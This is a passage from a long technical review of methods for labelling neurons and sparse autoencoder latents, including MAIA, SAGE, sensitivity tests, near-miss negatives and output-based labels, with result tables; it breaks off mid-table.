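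The prompt's instruction to update hypotheses only when activations are higher than in earlier experiments may have contributed. This instruction suits a search for the image that activates a neuron most strongly, but a weak response to an image that fits the label is often the best evidence that the label is wrong.

### An independent test with human raters

In June 2025, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues at UC San Diego compared MAIA with four other methods in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, using a measure that covers a neuron's whole range of activations. They asked raters to mark which images contained the concept named in a neuron's label, then estimated the correlation between those marks and the neuron's activations over all of ImageNet's validation images.

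To reduce the cost of human ratings, the team sampled mostly images on which the neuron was unusually active and which an image-text model, SigLIP, scored as likely to contain the concept. They then weighted the results to correct for this selection. A small random sample would not have worked because most concepts are rare. One ImageNet category makes up 50 of the 50,000 validation images, so 90 random images would usually include none from that category. With two raters and 90 images, each label cost $0.72, whereas having three people rate every image would have cost about $600 per label.

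Each method labelled 100 random neurons in a late layer of two networks. The table gives the average correlations based on human ratings alone, with standard errors between 0.009 and 0.018.

| Method | Source of the label | ResNet-50 | ViT-B-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | Concept list, fitted to all activations | 0.178 | 0.151 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Concept list, matched by an image-text model | 0.150 | 0.123 |
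| Describe-and-Dissect | Language model, one pass over top images | 0.158 | 0.067 |
| INVERT | ImageNet categories | 0.126 | 0.077 |
| MAIA | Experimenting agent | 0.122 | 0.094 |

MAIA came last on ResNet-50 and third on ViT-B-16, and its ranks stayed the same when the team combined the ratings with SigLIP's predictions. Some of the gaps are within the margin of error, but MAIA clearly did worse than Linear Explanations, which runs no experiments and can only use concepts from a fixed list. MAIA beat MILAN in a preliminary automated comparison, by 0.140 to 0.092 on ResNet-50 and by more on ViT-B-16. This agrees with the original result, but methods that need less compute had since overtaken MILAN.

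MAIA was also unreliable. On the first run it returned no description for about 10 of the ResNet-50 neurons and about 20 of the ViT-B-16 neurons, which the team had to rerun. This happened even though they had already replaced GPT-4V with the newer GPT-4o.

Oikarinen and colleagues suggest two reasons why the methods based on language models did poorly. Label quality varied a lot from neuron to neuron, and the methods concentrated on the highest activations, which made the labels too specific. For example, a neuron might respond strongly to tigers and weakly to other cats. The label "tigers" would score very well on the measure Rott Shaham and colleagues used, which rewards high activations, but would miss most of the neuron's range. Linear Explanations had an advantage here because it is the only one of the five methods that fits the whole range directly.

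The study covers only late layers of networks trained on ImageNet. Its raters were not experts and made errors about 13% of the time, which may favour simple labels over more exact ones. Oikarinen and colleagues think methods like MAIA might do better on sparse autoencoder latents, because these have fewer unrelated meanings and their top examples describe them better. That is plausible, but top examples can be misleading for latents too, as with the "buffer" latent that Delphi mislabelled.

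### Open models as the agent

MAIA originally depended on a proprietary model, which brought usage fees and rate limits. Schwettmann and colleagues had already found that the open model Llama 2 struggled with the simpler task in *FIND*, often inventing a function's output instead of running the function. Rott Shaham and colleagues tried open vision models, which also performed much worse than GPT-4V. Oikarinen and colleagues tried three more, with 7 to 19 billion parameters, and none worked. The models wrote code that would not run, lost track of the images in long prompts, and accepted only one image at a time. They were designed to answer questions about a picture, which is much easier than planning a series of experiments.

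OpenMAIA, presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025, was an effort to run MAIA on open models. By October 2026, *AnyBottle* (2026) was using MAIA to label visual concepts, with a prompt shortened for models that run locally. The prompt calls for small experiments, with one to three images or edits at a time, and the software instructs the agent to conclude after 25 rounds. These limits address long prompts but leave less room to test several hypotheses at once.

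### From images to text

SAGE, the first agent for text latents, appeared in November 2025. *Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents* describes another such agent, which uses targeted prompts to test competing hypotheses about Gemma 2. Working with text avoids some of the difficulties MAIA faced but introduces others.

Text probes are quick to produce and can be varied precisely. To test a vision neuron on a puppy instead of a kitten, MAIA needs an image model to draw or edit the picture, and the result may also differ in lighting, background or the animal's pose. A language agent can change "The vet weighed the kitten" to "The vet weighed the puppy" without altering any other word. It can write dozens of such sentences without a separate model and run them through the model under study in one batch.

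MAIA receives one activation for each image, with a highlighted region, whereas a latent has a separate activation at every token. That activation can depend on earlier words, as with the latent that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". An agent can find such a rule by changing one word at a time, but only if it reads the activations token by token. A sentence may activate the latent at an unexpected word, and an agent that looks only at the sentence's highest activation could take this as support for the wrong label.

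MAIA changes the images but never the neuron, so its labels describe only what activates the neuron. In a language model, an agent can also steer the latent, which lets it investigate cases like the "reputation" latent in Gemma 2 9B.

Finding a first activating input is still difficult, and is probably harder for latents than for the functions in *FIND*. Many latents respond to concepts narrower than "arachnids", so an agent that guesses random words may never activate them. Starting from top examples solves this for most latents, but not for those that never activated on the stored text.

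Rott Shaham and colleagues evaluated MAIA on 300 real neurons, and Oikarinen and colleagues paid roughly a dollar for each neuron they gave MAIA, whereas a single dictionary can hold millions of latents.

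## Tests of what top examples miss, 2025

A fixed test can gather some of the same evidence as an agent. It follows the same steps for every latent and doesn't need a model to decide what to try next. In 2025, several groups built such tests to find texts that resemble activating ones but leave the latent inactive, texts that should activate it but don't, and the latent's effects on the model's output.

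### Near-miss negatives

Random negatives rarely expose an over-broad label such as "animals" for the cat latent. Suppose a latent activates on one passage in 10,000, and its label fits those passages and nine times as many others. The latent is inactive on 90% of the passages the label fits. But a sample of 100 random passages has only about a 9% chance of including any of those inactive passages, so the label will usually get a perfect score.

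Gao and colleagues observed that the problem gets worse in larger dictionaries, because the latents become sparser and more specific. They experimented with labels made of short word patterns with wildcards, which take much less compute to produce but can express far less than English. They left estimating precision for ordinary English labels to future work.

Ma and colleagues instead select negatives by similarity. They look for sentences that are close to the activating ones but leave the latent inactive, since these are the most likely to falsify a label, or show that it is wrong. The invented cat latent shows how much this can matter. The earlier detection test had four sentences about cats and four random ones. Suppose the random ones are replaced with sentences about a puppy, a horse, a parrot and a goldfish:

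| Label | Detection, random negatives | Detection, near-miss negatives |
|---|---|---|
| "kittens" | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| "animals" | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| "words for cats" | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The label "animals" scores higher than "kittens" when the negatives are random, but no better than guessing when they are near misses. The two kinds of score are therefore not comparable, and a label that scores low on near misses may still be useful on ordinary text, where near misses are uncommon.

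Ma and colleagues found that close negatives exposed biases in existing labelling methods, which tend to produce labels that are too broad and ignore polysemanticity. They also divided each label into components and used a tree-based method to refine it over several rounds. Both changes improved the labels. Components should be especially useful for a latent like the one that fires on words about cats and on the names of months, because a label can list each pattern separately without becoming vague.

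### Stricter labels and the scores that test them

*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaces English labels with a small formal language. A label can specify an exact string, any form of a word, or any member of a category such as colours. It can also combine these in sequence, offer alternatives, or require a context. The label "a colour word in a political context" matches "Green Party" but not "green apple". A latent that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "can't" would get a label with two alternatives followed by an exact string, which leaves little room for the broader reading.

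These labels were about as accurate as English ones on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. Their median length was 41 characters, compared with 139 for labels written with a Delphi-style prompt. The precise format makes a label easier to test, but the labeller still saw only ten top examples, so it had no evidence of behaviour that those examples didn't show.

Boggust and colleagues also explain why a labelling method can look better or worse depending on the score. Detection and fuzzing test whether a label matches known activating text, so they penalise narrow labels and tolerate slightly broad ones. A score called clarity does the opposite. A model writes texts from the label, and software compares the latent's activations on them with its activations on random texts:

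clarity = 2 × AUC − 1

AUC is the probability that a text written from the label activates the latent more strongly than a random text, with ties counting as half. If the label is "kittens", every text activates the cat latent and clarity is 1, even though the label omits adult cats. If the label is "animals" and only a quarter of the texts mention a cat, AUC is 0.25 + 0.75/2, or 0.625, and clarity is 0.25. We can conclude that a method's labels have the right breadth only if it does well on both kinds of score.

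### Testing "reasoning" latents

Falsification can also overturn a claim about what kind of thing a latent represents. Researchers have identified "reasoning" latents by looking for latents that are more active on text with reasoning than on text without it. But text with reasoning tends to contain characteristic words, so a latent that responds only to those words would also pass this comparison.

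Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, test whether latents that seem to track reasoning are instead responding to words that often accompany it. They inject tokens into text to see whether the words alone activate the latent, and they use a language model to look for counterexamples. They also argue that theory predicts this problem, because the sparsity penalty can favour a simple, stable cue over the much more varied behaviour that the cue accompanies.

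The 2026 ICML version of this work, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, reports paraphrases of top-activating reasoning texts that suppress the latent. Steering with such latents changed benchmark results very little, although this part of the study was small. The results suggest that, at least in the settings tested, these latents can track cues that accompany reasoning. A labeller that sees only the top examples would have little chance of noticing this, because nearly all of them contain both the reasoning and the cues.

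### Feature sensitivity

Over-broad labels are only part of the problem, because a latent may also fail to activate on text that closely resembles its top examples. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define a latent's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on such text. They estimate it in four steps:

1. Software runs the language model over 2 million tokens and collects 15 short passages that activate the latent, ten of which are top examples.
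2. GPT-4.1 mini reads these passages and writes ten new ones with the same properties.
3. Software runs the new passages through the language model and checks whether the latent activates.
4. The sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it.

GPT-4.1 mini writes the passages without seeing a label. If it wrote them from the label "cats" and some failed to activate the latent, either the label or the latent could be at fault. In preliminary experiments, Tian and colleagues tried adding automatic labels to the prompt, and the new passages activated the latents less often. They think this was because some labels were too general, which agrees with what Ma and colleagues found using close negatives.

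The main analysis started with 10,000 latents from a dictionary of about a million for Gemma 2 2B. Tian and colleagues removed latents with too few activating passages and those that often stopped activating when the passages were shortened, which left 2,061. Most of these had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (just under 2%) had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less.

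So poor sensitivity affects a small share of interpretable latents. The share in the whole dictionary could well be higher, because the filters favoured common latents with simple, local triggers.

Tian and colleagues also checked whether the generated passages were at fault. People compared the passages with real examples for the same latent, without knowing which passages had activated it. They judged 79% of the 62 passages that had failed to activate the latent indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of those that had activated it. Only one of the 62 seemed unrelated. Poor writing by GPT-4.1 mini therefore doesn't explain most of the failures.

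This leaves at least two explanations. The latent may respond erratically to its concept, or it may follow a narrower rule that people did not notice. Feature absorption is an example of the second, where the latent for words starting with S does not activate on "short" because another latent covers it. A labeller who knew about this exception could include it in the label, but the sensitivity score shows only how many passages failed.

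How much this matters in practice depends on how people use the latent. A latent labelled "harmful requests" that activates on only half of harmful requests is a poor alarm, even if it never activates on anything else.

Sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew. Across 29 Gemma 2 dictionaries, the average was 0.92 to 0.94 for those with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. Tian and colleagues found the same trend in smaller autoencoders of seven types, including one designed to avoid the problems of scaling. Larger dictionaries need more labels, and those labels are on average less reliable guides to when the latents will activate.

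### Repairing sensitivity in TopK autoencoders

In September 2026, Huang, Jiang and colleagues identified one cause of low sensitivity and partly fixed it in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*. They studied TopK autoencoders, where a latent can drop out of the top k even if its own score barely changes, because another latent now scores higher. If the lowest-scoring latent in the top k scores 3.01 and the next one scores 3.00, a slight change in wording can swap them.

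Huang and colleagues trained autoencoders of three widths on GPT-2, each with three values of k, and measured how often an active latent stayed active when the text was paraphrased. For rare latents, the average sensitivity was:

| Factor | Values | Sensitivity of rare latents |
|---|---|---|
| k | 32, 64, 128 | 0.645, 0.591, 0.497 |
| Width | 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | 0.575, 0.589, 0.570 |

Sensitivity fell steadily as k increased but hardly changed with width. In support of the explanation, 94.1% of active latents in the group closest to the cutoff dropped out after paraphrasing, compared with 0.6% in the group farthest from it. Increasing k also made the reconstruction more accurate, so a developer who looked only at reconstruction error would have chosen the setting with the least reliable rare latents.

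The repair adds a term to the training objective. If a latent is active on the original text, this term keeps it ranked above its closest competitors on the paraphrase. The change raised the sensitivity of rare latents by 8.83 percentage points on new texts, with little change in reconstruction or in the number of latents in use. The gain is useful, but many rare latents would still become inactive after a paraphrase.

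These results differ from those of Tian and colleagues, who found that sensitivity fell with width and rose with the number of active latents. The studies are hard to compare directly because Tian and colleagues' largest dictionaries use JumpReLU, where each latent has its own threshold and doesn't have to rank among the strongest to be active. Those dictionaries are also far wider, and their latents are much rarer. The "rare" latents in the GPT-2 study are active on between 0.5% and 5% of the activations sampled, whereas the average latent in the million-latent Gemma dictionary is active on about 0.01% of tokens. It is therefore unclear whether the repair would help in the dictionaries where labelling is hardest.

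Paraphrasing is also an imperfect test. A latent that responds to the word "kitten" should become inactive when the paraphrase uses "young cat" instead. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some latents may represent exact wording. One inactive probe prompt is therefore weak evidence against a label, and several versions of the same prompt are much more informative.

### Labels from the output side

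Even a perfect set of activating texts does not show what a latent promotes, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested two ways of writing labels from the latent's effects.

**Vocabulary projection** needs no text at all. A language model's last step multiplies its final activation by an unembedding matrix, W_U, to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Vocabulary projection applies this step directly to the latent's decoder direction:

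w = W_U LayerNorm(dᵢ)

LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step. The largest entries of w indicate the tokens the latent promotes, and the smallest indicate those it suppresses. GPT-4o mini writes a label from the top and bottom 50 tokens. The calculation takes very little compute, but it skips all the layers between the latent and the output, which may be why it worked worse for latents in early layers.

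**Token Change** includes those layers. Software runs 32 random prompts of 32 tokens each through the model, first normally and then with the latent held at a high activation. For each token t in the vocabulary, it computes

Δₜ = average of (logit of t with steering − logit of t without steering)

over all prompts and positions. GPT-4o mini then writes a label from the 20 tokens at each end of the list. For the cat latent, "darling" might have a large positive Δ even though none of the prompts mention cats or affection. Because this method changes the latent and measures the result, it provides causal evidence, which vocabulary projection does not. It is still a fixed procedure, with the same number of prompts for each latent and no follow-up.

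Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared these labels with labels from top examples on two tests. In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro writes five sentences that should activate the latent according to the label and five that shouldn't. The label passes if the first group has the higher average activation. In the output test, a judge model reads three sets of text, one generated while steering the latent and two while steering random latents, and has to pick the set that matches the label. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

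The table gives the percentage of labels that passed for Gemma 2 2B. It separates autoencoders trained on the residual stream from those trained on the outputs of the MLP layers, which process each token separately.

| Evidence for the label | Residual, input | Residual, output | MLP, input | MLP, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples | 56.6 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 35.1 |
| Vocabulary projection | 50.1 | 56.5 | 20.9 | 37.2 |
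| Token Change | 44.7 | 54.9 | 22.3 | 40.3 |
| All three, one label from the combined data | 66.6 | 64.9 | 55.7 | 48.7 |
| All three, separate labels joined together | 57.7 | 66.9 | 31.6 | 49.9 |

Labels written from top examples did better on the input test, while labels written from effects did better on the output test. For MLP latents, labels from top examples barely beat guessing on the output test. A single label written from all the data beat every individual method on both tests, by about 5 to 10 points. The only experiment it needed was one standard round of steering.

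But the input test is lenient. The label "animals" would pass for the cat latent if just one of the five test sentences written from it mentioned a cat and the neutral sentences left the latent inactive. The higher scores therefore don't show that the combined labels were more precise. Wording also affected the scores. Joining the three labels instead of writing a single label from the combined data cut the input score for MLP latents from 55.7 to 31.6, perhaps because the parts about outputs misled the model that wrote the test sentences.

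Gur-Arieh and colleagues then compared two labels for each of 100 latents, one from top examples and one from vocabulary projection. They chose latents whose labels had passed both tests. In 41% of cases the two labels were similar. In 23% the output label was a more general version of the input label, and in another 23% the two described different aspects that made sense together. One latent in this last group activated on political events and milestones and promoted words for days, weeks and months. In the remaining 13% the labels had no clear connection.

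Output labels can also help find a first activating input for latents that have no top examples. In a test on 1,850 apparently dead latents, prompts based on their output labels and token lists activated 62% of the residual-stream latents but only 9% of the MLP ones. Most of the successful prompts were just a start-of-text marker followed by one token, which is very unlike normal text. These prompts give a labeller a starting point but don't establish what the latent does in practice.

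Both output methods depend on lists of tokens, so they may fail for latents that track something hard to express in words, such as a position in the text.

### Where a fixed test stops

A labelling pipeline could run all of these tests on every latent and give the results to a model that writes one label. The evidence would then include some near misses, some similar texts that failed to activate the latent, and the tokens the latent promotes. The model could also draft several labels and keep the best. Transluce, a research group, did this for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and its labels passed the input test 89.8% of the time, compared with 85.6% for ordinary labels from top examples. None of this requires an agent, so a fair test of an agent should compare it with a pipeline given the same kinds of evidence.

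An agent becomes useful when the next test depends on the last result. Suppose four of ten new passages about cats activate a latent. The score is 0.4 whether the latent is erratic, responds only to pet cats, or skips "kitten" because another latent covers it. To find out which, someone has to compare the failures, form a guess, and change one word at a time. A fixed set of near misses has a similar limitation. Sentences about dogs are good negatives for testing the label "animals", but if the label is narrowed to "cats", the useful negatives might be about lions, and the set may not include any.

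The same applies when a latent's inputs and outputs differ. For the latent that activates on business competition and promotes the concept of war, the next step might be to steer it in prompts about business and in prompts about gardening, to see whether the effect depends on context. Random prompts would rarely allow that comparison. The tree-based method of Ma and colleagues revises labels repeatedly. SAGE, by Han and colleagues, goes further by designing targeted experiments to test several competing explanations of a latent and using the results to refine them.

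## SAGE: an agent that tests labels on language-model latents, November 2025

SAGE (SAE Agentic Explainer) applies MAIA's approach to language models. Han and colleagues posted the work in November 2025 and published it in March 2026 in the industry track of EACL, a computational linguistics conference. They objected to one-pass labels because different labelling models often describe the same latent differently, and because a single description tends to leave out part of what a polysemantic latent responds to. SAGE therefore starts with several competing hypotheses about a latent and tests them side by side.

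### Four roles and a loop

SAGE uses one language model, GPT-5, in four roles. The explainer reads the latent's top examples and writes the first hypotheses. The designer writes a test text for each hypothesis, and the analyzer reads the latent's activations on that text. The reviewer decides what to do with the hypothesis and later writes the final label.

Han and colleagues describe this division of roles inconsistently. In one part of the paper, the explainer writes the tests and the analyzer decides the outcomes. The inconsistency probably matters little, since GPT-5 fills every role. But using the same model throughout also means that the roles are not independent checks. If GPT-5 misreads a pattern when acting as the explainer, it may well misread it again when acting as the reviewer.

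The explainer receives ten top examples from Neuronpedia with their activations. It lists the patterns it finds and states four hypotheses, including an alternative explanation and a guess about what might leave the latent inactive. The prompt requires each hypothesis to be precise ("English -tion suffixes", not "English words") and testable by running the model. For the invented cat latent, whose top examples are all about kittens at the vet, the four hypotheses might be "words for young animals", "words for cats", "veterinary equipment" and "no activation on dogs in the same setting".

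In each turn, GPT-5 writes a test text for every hypothesis that is still open, and software runs the text through the model under study. There are four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Result of the test | Next step | Example for the cat latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Strong activation, as predicted | Keep the hypothesis | "Words for cats", after "A tabby sat on the wall" |
| Reject | Repeated failures or contradictions | Drop the hypothesis | "Veterinary equipment", after several sentences about syringes |
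| Refine | A partial match | Rewrite the hypothesis and the test | "Words for young animals", active on "kitten" but not on "puppy" |
| Refute | Activations contradict the prediction | Keep the hypothesis and write a different test | "Words for cats", inactive on one oddly worded sentence |

"Refute" is a confusing name, because the hypothesis survives. The aim is to find out why the expected activation did not appear.

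Han and colleagues write the step as

(next hypothesis, next test, status) = Transition(hypothesis, test, activation)

but the transition is just GPT-5 following a prompt. The paper gives no numerical rule for how strong an activation has to be before GPT-5 accepts a hypothesis. Every hypothesis, test and activation goes into a running record, which GPT-5 uses when it writes the next test.

The loop stops when GPT-5 has accepted or rejected every hypothesis, or when the loop reaches a limit on turns. The reviewer then goes through all the results. Its prompt requires it to check that each hypothesis has had at least two or three tests, that the hypotheses do not contradict each other, and that every strongly activating token from the top examples has been tested. If it finds a gap, it can request two or three more short sentences per hypothesis. After three such reviews, it must conclude.

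If several accepted hypotheses don't overlap, the final label lists them separately. For example, one latent in layer 3 of Qwen3-4b got a two-part label. The latent activates on "amnesty" as an ordinary noun, but not in "Amnesty International". It also activates on "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong", but not on "Amsterdam" or "hamster". It is hard to think of an informative phrase that covers both parts.

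### From "n't" to "can't"

Another Qwen3-4b latent, in layer 23, had the one-pass label "English negative contractions using 'n't'". If that label is right, the latent should activate on "won't" and "don't" as well as "can't". SAGE tried "won't" in its second test and "don't" in its tenth, and the activation was zero both times. The final label describes a detector for the suffix of "can't". The latent activates moderately on the "'t" after "can", regardless of surrounding punctuation or line breaks, with some activation on other tokens.

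Testing a sentence with "don't" gives about the clearest evidence of this kind, because the sentence fits only one of the two labels. If all the top examples contained "can't", they would fit both labels, although ten in a row would hint at the narrower one.

A less clear-cut case is a latent in layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B. Neuronpedia's one-pass label for it is about multithreading and thread safety, "especially lock-related constructs and events". In programming, a lock stops two parts of a program from changing the same data at once. SAGE confirmed that the latent activates on locking code in Python, C++ and Java. It then tested ordinary uses of "lock", such as "He turned the lock on the door", as well as the words "unlock" and "Sherlock", and the latent stayed at its baseline. The final label lists the code constructs and excludes the everyday uses.

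The earlier one-pass label, about multithreading, already implied that a door lock would not fit, although Han and colleagues call that label vague. The experiment confirmed this boundary. The two one-pass labels on Neuronpedia's page for this latent, one of them by GPT-4o mini, also agree fairly well with each other. SAGE added measured evidence for the boundary and a list of the constructs that fall within it.

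A third example is a latent in layer 3 of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The one-pass label describes land-based habitats, ecosystems and animals. SAGE found that the latent responds to the word "terrestrial" and fragments of it, and weakly to "aquatic" when the two words appear in the same list. As with "can't", the one-pass labeller described a topic or a grammatical class, but the latent responds to a particular string.

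Han and colleagues chose these examples, so we can't use them to estimate how often SAGE finds such corrections. The extra precision also isn't always easy to use. One label begins "Expository-definition scaffolding (endowed-with PPs and predicate coordination", where PPs are prepositional phrases. Most people looking up that latent would struggle to predict from this label when it activates.

### Generative and predictive accuracy

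Han and colleagues score the labels in two ways. For generative accuracy, a language model sees only the label and writes N sentences that should activate the latent. The score is the share that activate it strongly:

generative accuracy = (number of sentences whose highest activation exceeds T) / N

T = 0.5 × (highest activation in the ten top examples)

Suppose the cat latent reaches 8 in its top examples, so T is 4. Ten sentences written from the label "kittens" all reach 7, so its score is 1.0. Of ten sentences written from "animals", only three mention a cat, so its score is 0.3. Ten sentences written from the best label, "words for cats", are all about cats, but two use "tabby", which activates the latent at only 3. Its score is 0.8, lower than that of "kittens".

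Like the clarity score, the measure heavily penalises broad labels but doesn't penalise narrow ones. Because the threshold is high, it can also penalise a label for correctly covering the latent's weaker activations. If a label scores 0.3, some of the other 70% of sentences may still have activated the latent, but below the threshold.

Predictive accuracy is close to the simulation score of Bills and colleagues. A simulator model reads the label and a passage that the explainer has not seen, and gives each token a probability for every activation level from 0 to 10. The predicted activation is the average level, weighted by those probabilities:

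predicted activation = Σᵥ v × p(v), for v = 0, 1, …, 10

If the simulator gives level 9 a probability of 0.6 and level 4 a probability of 0.4, the prediction is 7.0. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and real activations, averaged over passages with high, medium and low activation. It is lower for a label that misses part of the range but, like the simulation score, it penalises broad labels only lightly.

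### Results on 120 latents

The main experiment compared SAGE with a baseline that wrote labels in one pass, in the style of Neuronpedia. It covered three models, four layers in each, and ten random latents per layer. GPT-5 wrote the labels for both methods, and both used the same top examples.

| Model | Layer | Generative, one pass | Generative, SAGE | Predictive, one pass | Predictive, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
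| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 7 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 11 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 23 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-4b | 3 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-4b | 7 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-4b | 11 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-4b | 23 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
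| Gemma 2 2B | 7 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 11 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 23 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Unweighted mean | | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

SAGE nearly doubled the average generative accuracy and beat the baseline in every row. The 458% gain that Han and colleagues highlight comes from the last layer of GPT-OSS-20b, where the baseline scored only 0.12. Predictive accuracy rose by 0.07 on average, but by 0.05 or less in eight of the twelve rows.

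Both methods had their lowest generative scores on Qwen3-4b. The dictionaries for that model are transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Neuronpedia lists 163,840 latents for the layer 7 transcoder, and the Gemma dictionaries have a tenth as many. The type of dictionary, its size, or something about the model itself could make the Qwen latents harder to label.

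Each row covers only ten latents, so the results are noisy. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with SAGE, allows a rough estimate of the noise. It reused SAGE's generative accuracy on 300 latents per layer, and in one comparison of two labelling methods it found a difference of 24.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4.3 points either way. Such an interval narrows with the square root of the sample size, so with ten latents it would be about 4.3 × √30, or 24 points, either way. Only six of the twelve generative gains in the table are larger than that.

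Across all 120 latents, generative accuracy improves by an average of 28 points, with an interval of about 7 points either way. The overall improvement is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but the differences between layers and models may well be.

The baseline's average of 30% also looks reasonable, because it falls within the range of 19% to 54% that one-pass labels by GPT-5 scored in the six layers He and colleagues tested. But Neuronpedia offers both older and newer one-pass methods, and Han and colleagues don't specify which they used. The site's developers introduced a newer method partly because it gives more concise labels.

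### How much of the gain comes from experiments

SAGE selects labels with nearly the same test that generative accuracy uses to score them. In SAGE's loop, GPT-5 writes text to fit a hypothesis, checks whether the latent activates strongly, and keeps the hypothesis if it does. Generative accuracy then repeats this with new sentences. Because the sentences are new and the activations are real, a high score does mean that the label can be used to activate the latent. But SAGE should be expected to beat a method that doesn't select labels this way on this metric.

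Selecting for activation can also make labels too narrow. In *SAEExplainer*, He and colleagues train a labelling model to prefer labels whose test sentences activate the latent most. When they gave it ten candidate labels per latent to choose from instead of two, generative accuracy rose, but the labels described the latent's effect on the output less well. They attribute this to the labels' narrower scope. Many of SAGE's published labels name an exact word or fragment, which makes it easy to write sentences that activate the latent. If the latent also responds more weakly to related words, leaving them out of the label would not lower its generative accuracy.

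SAGE's gain is much smaller on predictive accuracy, which is the more independent check because the loop never requires GPT-5 to predict activations token by token.

Han and colleagues leave a bigger gap in the evidence by never scoring SAGE's first hypotheses before testing them. The explainer's prompt requires several specific claims, so GPT-5 might have written narrower labels than the baseline's even without an experiment. Scoring the untested hypotheses would separate the effect of the prompt from that of the tests.

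SAGE also uses more computation than the baseline, making several calls for each hypothesis over many turns, while the baseline makes one call to GPT-5. A fairer baseline would use as much computation as SAGE to draft labels, test each on generated sentences and keep the best. Such a baseline might do well. When Parkhamchuk and Payne built a different agent, a simple script that kept the highest-scoring label beat both the agent and one-pass Delphi on the scores they used.

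The paper's only ablation varies the number of initial hypotheses. Predictive accuracy was 0.648 with five, 0.664 with ten and 0.667 with fifteen. Han and colleagues conclude that ten is the best default, but the number is four in both the prompt and their description of the main experiment, so it is unclear which setting produced the main results. The scores changed so little that the choice may not matter for predictive accuracy, and the paper does not report its effect on generative accuracy.

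Among the paper's smaller errors, one published example is listed as latent 148551 in a Gemma dictionary of 16,384 latents, so either the dictionary or the index is wrong. This makes the example hard to check but doesn't affect the scores.

Han and colleagues also claim that SAGE's labels are more consistent, which was one of their reasons for building it, but they report no test of consistency. An obvious test would have been to run SAGE twice on the same latents, or with a different model in place of GPT-5.

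### Causes of activation, and boundaries

Han and colleagues describe generative accuracy as a test of "causal validity". This is fair for the input side, since changing "can't" to "don't" and watching the activation drop to zero tests what causes the latent to activate. But SAGE never steers, so it cannot test what the latent causes in the model's output. For the latent that activates on business competition and promotes the concept of war, SAGE could produce an exact label about business that gets a high generative accuracy but doesn't mention war. The omission probably matters most in late layers, where Arad and colleagues found that latents had their clearest effects on the output.

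The best argument for SAGE is its use of near-miss negatives, but neither of its scores captures much of their value. A label that ends with "natural-language uses of 'lock' remain at baseline" contains a real finding. Generative accuracy doesn't test that exclusion, because its sentences are all meant to activate the latent. Predictive accuracy uses passages from groups with high, medium and low activation, and few of them are likely to mention a door lock.

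Individual corrections like the one for "can't" are valid even if one doubts the scores, because the broad label's prediction about "won't" and "don't" was wrong.

Testing whether SAGE's labels have sharp boundaries in general requires near misses (texts just outside a label) that SAGE did not write itself. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) later ran such a test on 100 Gemma 2 2B latents. The near misses left the latent inactive 73% of the time.

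## Agents that tied with one-pass labelling, first half of 2026

*Automating interpretability with agents* describes an agent that Parkhamchuk and Payne built in the autumn 2025 cohort of SPAR, a mentored research programme in AI alignment. The agent has more tools than SAGE, including steering, but it did no better than Delphi's one-pass labels on Delphi's detection, fuzzing and embedding scores. SAGE, by contrast, made its largest gains on a score that closely resembles the tests in its own loop.

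### Nineteen faulty labels out of fifty

Parkhamchuk and Payne began by checking where Delphi goes wrong. They took the first 50 latents of a 16,384-latent dictionary for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and compared each Delphi label with one written by a person. A good label had to cover most of the latent's activations in one or two short sentences, hold up on edge cases, have clear boundaries, and mention any clear effect on the output. Nineteen labels failed:

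| Fault | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | A long list of tokens that missed a pattern at paragraph breaks |
| Describes inputs, although the latent is better explained by its outputs | 7 | A label for a latent that anticipates words related to applications |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | 89 words on weekdays and time ranges, for a latent about times in event announcements |
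| Factually wrong | 2 | "Short substrings", for a latent that activates on tokens ending in "u" |

With 50 latents, the 38% failure rate has a margin of error of about 13 points. The rate also depends on what the labels are for. Delphi's standard labeller isn't given the tokens a latent promotes, so it had little chance of avoiding the seven output failures. Someone who only wants to know when a latent activates might count just the other 12.

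### Probes, steering, scoring and memory

The agent's tools address these faults. To get the breadth right, it can read passages from every band of activation strength, along with inactive passages that resemble the active ones. Its most useful tool writes probe prompts and measures the latent on them. There are four kinds, shown here for the invented cat latent and the label "words for cats":

| Probe | Purpose | Example |
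|---|---|---|
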